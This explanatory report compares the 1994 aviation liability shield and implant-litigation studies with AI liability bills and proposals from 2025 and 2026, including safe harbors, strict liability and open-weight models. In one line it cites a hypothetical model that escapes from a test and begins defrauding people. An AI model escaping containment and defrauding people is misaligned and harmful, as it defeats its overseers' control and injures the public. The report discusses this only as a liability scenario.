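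The journalist Kevin Drum, who had not read the paper, asked in the Mother Jones article *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* why losing the right to sue would make pilots careful if the risk of dying did not. Any increase in care is even more surprising because the plaintiffs were often the families of dead pilots. The families could also still sue others, such as mechanics.

The 2008 draft partly answers Drum's question. Pilots already have strong reasons to avoid serious crashes, the economists wrote, so the Act should mainly have reduced minor accidents, and in their data only minor accidents fell. But minor accidents were just 12 percent of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce an 11 percent drop, an effect the economists themselves thought was too large to believe. They also estimated that the Act would prevent about 58 deaths a year, which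 makes little sense if serious accidents did not decline. According to Tabarrok's summary, the published version found that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also fell. That makes the 11 percent drop more plausible but weakens the draft's answer to Drum.

Commercial owners may explain part of the response. Corporations owned about 28 percent of the aircraft in the sample. A charter company whose passengers sue after a crash can no longer count on the manufacturer to share the cost, so the company and its insurer have a financial reason to retire old airplanes or stop flying them at night. Comparing corporate and private owners could test this explanation.

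The study provides reasonable evidence that accidents did not rise among aircraft that lost coverage, and weaker evidence that moral hazard explains why they fell. Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying the result to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and its customers have a lot of safety information. The study measures accidents and owners' behavior while holding manufacturers' designs constant, so it does not measure innovation and cannot show whether the Act made companies bolder or more careless with new aircraft.

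### Lawsuits over medical implants

Research on liability and innovation is scarce. When Galasso and Luo wrote *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), they knew of only two earlier statistical studies, one by Viscusi and Moore and their own from 2017. Neither examined the Act. The 2019 paper, published in final form as Galasso and Luo (2022), was about medical implants.

Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the 1980s. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant and received a few thousand dollars in total revenue from them. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

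Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced a similar wave of lawsuits. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying materials for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves and pacemakers. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell.

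The shortage of materials explains the fall in implant patenting better than a loss of customers or implant makers' fear of liability. The number of implant operations did not drop noticeably. Foreign implant makers faced the same U.S. liability law when they sold in the United States, but they could buy materials abroad more easily, and their patenting fell less. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, because suppliers earned nearly all their money in other markets.

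This is strong evidence of a chilling effect, in which fear of lawsuits leads companies to abandon useful products or research. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have provided benefits of at least $4.1 billion a year, though that figure does not fully count the injuries that failed devices would have caused. The suppliers were also in an unusual position. They earned almost nothing from implants and had little control over their design, so leaving the market was an easy decision. Cessna and Piper, by contrast, designed their own airplanes, and selling aircraft was their main business.

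Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects companies that supply materials or components for implants, as long as they did not help design, test or produce the implant and what they supplied was not defective. Suppliers can ask the court to dismiss them from a case before legal costs mount. Within four or five years, implant patenting by U.S. companies had returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. The recovery is weaker evidence than the decline, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and agreed to cover suppliers' legal risks.

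The 1998 law still let patients sue the company that designed and made the implant. The General Aviation Revitalization Act takes away claims against the manufacturer, so evidence that protecting suppliers helped innovation provides only limited support for the Act.

### When lawsuits target the manufacturer

Galasso and Luo's later study is closer to the aviation case because it examines lawsuits against the companies that made the products. Their 2024 draft, published in a journal as Galasso and Luo (2026), covered 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, the companies being sued were about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the category at issue. Their competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less.

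The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Patenting did not slow, so the companies seem to have kept inventing while they held back new products. Still, the litigation lasted about seven years on average, so patients could have waited a long time for a better device. Aircraft manufacturers faced continual suits over old models, so any similar delay could have lasted longer for them.

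A bad product could cause both lawsuits and a slowdown in new products, which would make litigation look more harmful than it is. To account for this, Galasso and Luo used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, that blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices fell for a reason unrelated to their quality, and Galasso and Luo again found that litigation reduced new product applications. They also found that devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, with fewer reports of death and injury.

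## How debates over AI liability use the aviation case

People debating AI liability cite how lawsuits and insurance costs hurt aircraft makers in the 1980s, but the AI liability bills of 2025 and 2026 do not mention the General Aviation Revitalization Act. A comparison with the Act is still useful because some people want to protect AI developers from lawsuits, as Congress protected aircraft makers, but on very different terms.

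### Lawsuits and the insurance crisis

J. Storrs Hall tells the boldest version of the aviation story in *Where Is My Flying Car?* In passages that Works in Progress quotes, he writes that private aviation was "strangled by the explosion of product-liability lawsuits." He says juries made enormous awards over accidents that had no reasonable connection to wrongdoing by the manufacturer. Hall sees the lawsuits as part of a wider aversion to risk that also held back nuclear power.

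Hall's claim is about aircraft, and the evidence supports only a weaker version of it, that lawsuits deepened a slump with other causes. A similar argument is easy to make about AI, since nobody can foresee every way a new model might fail.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) lists airplane makers among the many businesses that could not afford or could not get insurance in the 1980s because the courts had become so unpredictable. He cites the legal scholar George Priest rather than Hall, and his discussion of liability does not mention the Act.

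Insurers retreated from aviation. Lloyd's of London said it would insure the risks of flying but "not the risks of the American legal system." But the insurance crisis went far beyond aircraft. Works in Progress reports that the annual premium for Los Angeles's transit provider rose from $67,000 to $1.7 million, and that 40 percent of day-care centers canceled their insurance. Falling interest rates contributed to the crisis by reducing what insurers could expect to earn on their investments. Aircraft makers' insurance troubles therefore reflect more than the cost of lawsuits over aircraft.

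Courts often ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable. Ball's main argument is that almost any misuse of a human-level intelligence is foreseeable, because people use intelligence for everything. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers are not liable when a customer uses them to commit fraud. He also expects plaintiffs to sue whichever company has the most money. If a business caused harm with Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup, the easiest target would be Anthropic, the American company that made one of the underlying models.

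Ball proposes a safe harbor, a liability shield for companies that meet stated conditions. The government would license private organizations to set safety standards, and developers could choose to have one of them certify and audit them every year. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims (civil suits over injury or damage) arising from other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private organization could revoke it if the developer broke the rules.

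Under Ball's proposal, developers would still be liable for harm their systems caused when no user had misbehaved. His example is a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. The proposal also leaves out self-driving cars, drones and robots, because he tentatively thinks existing law handles them reasonably well. These are the AI products most like aircraft, so leaving them out limits how much the aviation case can support his proposal. The proposal's closest link to aviation is the aircraft manufacturers' complaint that they paid for crashes caused by pilots.

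### The case for making developers pay

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) contrasts liability, a "stick" that deters harm and compensates victims, with immunity, a "carrot" offered in return for audits and disclosure. Supporters of liability argue that a company that must pay for harm will look for dangers before it releases a product. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the same point. The Institute for Law & AI wants the costs to fall on those who are responsible for the harm and most able to prevent it. It recommends joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible company.

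The argument for liability is strongest when the victims are outsiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt other people. Customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product, which gives its maker a reason to be careful even without lawsuits, but outsiders have no such influence. Most victims of small-plane crashes are aboard, whereas an AI system that helped someone attack a city would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with its developer.

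Liability can also be too weak. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause a disaster costing $500 billion, and a precaution would reduce the chance of that disaster by 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worth $500 million to society but at most $50 million to the company, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer they own together. The insurer would have a reason to monitor them, but insurance can also make developers less careful. Economists studied the same problem, called moral hazard, among aircraft owners.

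### Bills that would shield developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors their products make when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the product's specification, a description of how it built and tested the product, and a clear account of the product's known limitations. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

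Under the bill, a patient harmed by a faulty AI diagnosis could sue the doctor but not the developer. According to the bill's findings, professionals have a duty to understand the tools they use. Evidence that aircraft owners took more care after losing the right to sue modestly supports this idea. But those aircraft had fixed designs, while an AI developer can keep improving a product it still runs. The bill could also shift costs to professionals and their insurers, as the Act apparently did to repair shops and flight schools.

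The liability shield in Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers much larger harms. The bill defines these "critical harms" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

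Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The bill would therefore block claims of ordinary negligence over the worst disasters but not over smaller ones. For example, if an autonomous system's criminal conduct killed 50 people and did little property damage, their families could still sue the developer for negligence, but they could not if it killed 150.

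OpenAI supported Illinois's SB3444. According to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, the company said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and it argued against a patchwork of state rules. The bill stalled. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page lists its last action as a return to the Assignments Committee on May 22. In July the governor signed a different AI law, which adds reporting requirements for large developers, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

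### Bills that would make suing easier

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, take the opposite approach in their 2025 AI LEAD Act (S. 2937). The bill would create a federal right to sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Developers would be strictly liable for dangerous defects, even if someone had misused the product in a foreseeable way. Complying with safety regulations would not by itself defeat a claim.

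The AI LEAD Act would give a claimant four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. It has no statute of repose, so a developer's liability would have no fixed end. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the claimant could in some cases collect from the business that used the AI system. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, regardless of when the harm occurred.

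The findings of both the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act describe liability for AI as uncertain. Lummis's RISE Act would reduce that uncertainty by blocking claims, while Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would do so by setting out the rules for bringing them.

Most later federal proposals would expand developers' liability or leave existing claims in place:

- In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes claims against developers much like those in the AI LEAD Act.
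- In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan announced a draft that would override some state laws on AI development but keep existing common-law claims, according to the Cato Institute. It would require large developers to hire licensed private auditors, much like the organizations Ball proposes. But the draft would give immunity from lawsuits to the auditors, except for willful misconduct, and not to the developers.
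- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- On October 1 Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for the developers and operators of AI agents that hack computers, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
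- Days later Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, said would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

Protecting developers from liability still has support. Recommendations to Congress summarized by The Fulcrum would shield them when a third party misuses their tools. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan new legislation on AI companies' liability, but that it would be unlikely to pass while President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, is in office.

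### How the Act differs from the AI shields

| | The 1994 Act | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When protection starts | 18 years after delivery | At deployment | At release | At certification |
| Claims by bystanders | Allowed | No exception | No exception for critical harms | Blocked if a user's misuse caused the harm |
| Concealment | Exception for deceiving the FAA | Exception for fraud or knowing misrepresentation | No separate exception; no shield for intentional or reckless harm | Exception for deceit |
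| Prior government certification | Required | None | None; a federal testing agreement is optional | Private, by a licensed organization |
| Effect of an update | A new part gets its own 18 years | Developer must update its documents within 30 days | New documents needed if the developer foresees a material change | No clock; annual audits |

The largest difference is when protection begins. The Act protects an aircraft's maker after 18 years, when the aircraft has a long record in use, whereas an AI shield that starts at release covers a product before it has any record in general use. Some defects would appear quickly, because a popular model handles an enormous number of requests in its first weeks. But ordinary use may reveal little about rare disasters. Most V-tail Bonanzas, for example, flew for years without breaking up.

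The AI shields also lack the Act's exceptions for patients and bystanders. The RISE Act would block claims by patients whose doctors use AI, and SB 3444 would block many claims by bystanders. Ball's proposal also lacks an exception for bystanders, such as victims of scams or cyberattacks, who usually have no relationship with the company whose model the criminal used.

The Act's exception for concealment depends on the disclosures the FAA requires. AI developers in the United States do not need a similar agency's approval before releasing a model. The RISE Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers to disclose a newly discovered, serious failure within 30 days. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its protection for later harm caused by the omission. A missed deadline is easier for a victim to prove than knowing deception, though the victim would still need to show when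 the developer learned of the failure.

Under SB 3444, the developer writes its own safety protocol, and no outside body has to approve it. Ball's private certifiers would be closer to the independent inspection that made the Act's argument plausible, but how close would depend on whether they were willing to turn down companies that pay them and can switch to another certifier.

The Act gives each new part its own time limit, a rule that would be hard to apply to updates of AI models. Further training can change a model's behavior in many areas at once, so a court may have no separate "part" to examine. Ball notes that developers already make small changes to their models almost every week. If each change restarted the clock for the whole model, the model would never become old enough for protection, but if no change did, a developer could add a dangerous ability to an old model and still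 claim protection. A test like the one in *Caldwell*, which depended on whether the manufacturer had substantively changed the relevant warning, would avoid both results. SB 3444 also uses a material difference as a test, but bases it on what the developer reasonably foresees.

### A model that lasts three years

An 18-year cutoff like the Act's would give almost no relief to a developer that releases a model in 2026, runs it on its own computers, and withdraws it in 2029. The cutoff would bar claims only over harm that happened after 2044, but someone harmed on the model's last day, with four years to sue, would have to file by 2033 anyway. The main exception would be delayed harm, such as harm from a security flaw in software that the model wrote in 2028 and a company was still using in 2045.

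Shortening the limit to match an AI model's life would change its effect. For an airplane that flies for 30 years, 18 years is 60 percent of its working life. For a model used for three years, the same share is about 22 months, so the developer would gain protection while many people were still using the model. For most AI models, a liability shield would have to cover products still on the market to make much difference.

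Open-weight models are more like airplanes. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download a copy and run it. Developers cannot recall those copies, and Ball notes that people can often remove the models' safeguards cheaply. A model released in 2026 could therefore still cause harm in the 2030s, leaving its developer with a liability tail.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, wrote a model bill that would make advanced AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove a defect. Developers of open-weight models would remain strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions, for five years after release. This period is much shorter than the Act's 18 years, but the liability would be far broader while it lasted.

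AI developers also share the aircraft makers' uncertainty about future claims. Cessna's managers and insurers struggled to predict costs even with decades of crashes to study, and insurers have much less experience with AI. The Act reduced this uncertainty by setting a time limit that a judge can usually check from a delivery record. The AI shields would give less certainty, because they depend on disputed questions such as whether a developer was reckless or followed its own protocol. A developer might win and still spend years in court, which was one of the aircraft makers' main complaints.

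An AI company might also respond to lawsuits by refusing risky customers. A developer that earns very little from medical uses of a general-purpose model could stop serving hospitals, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. This possibility would be a better argument for a narrow shield like the RISE Act than anything in the aviation record, but only if medical customers were a small part of the developer's business.
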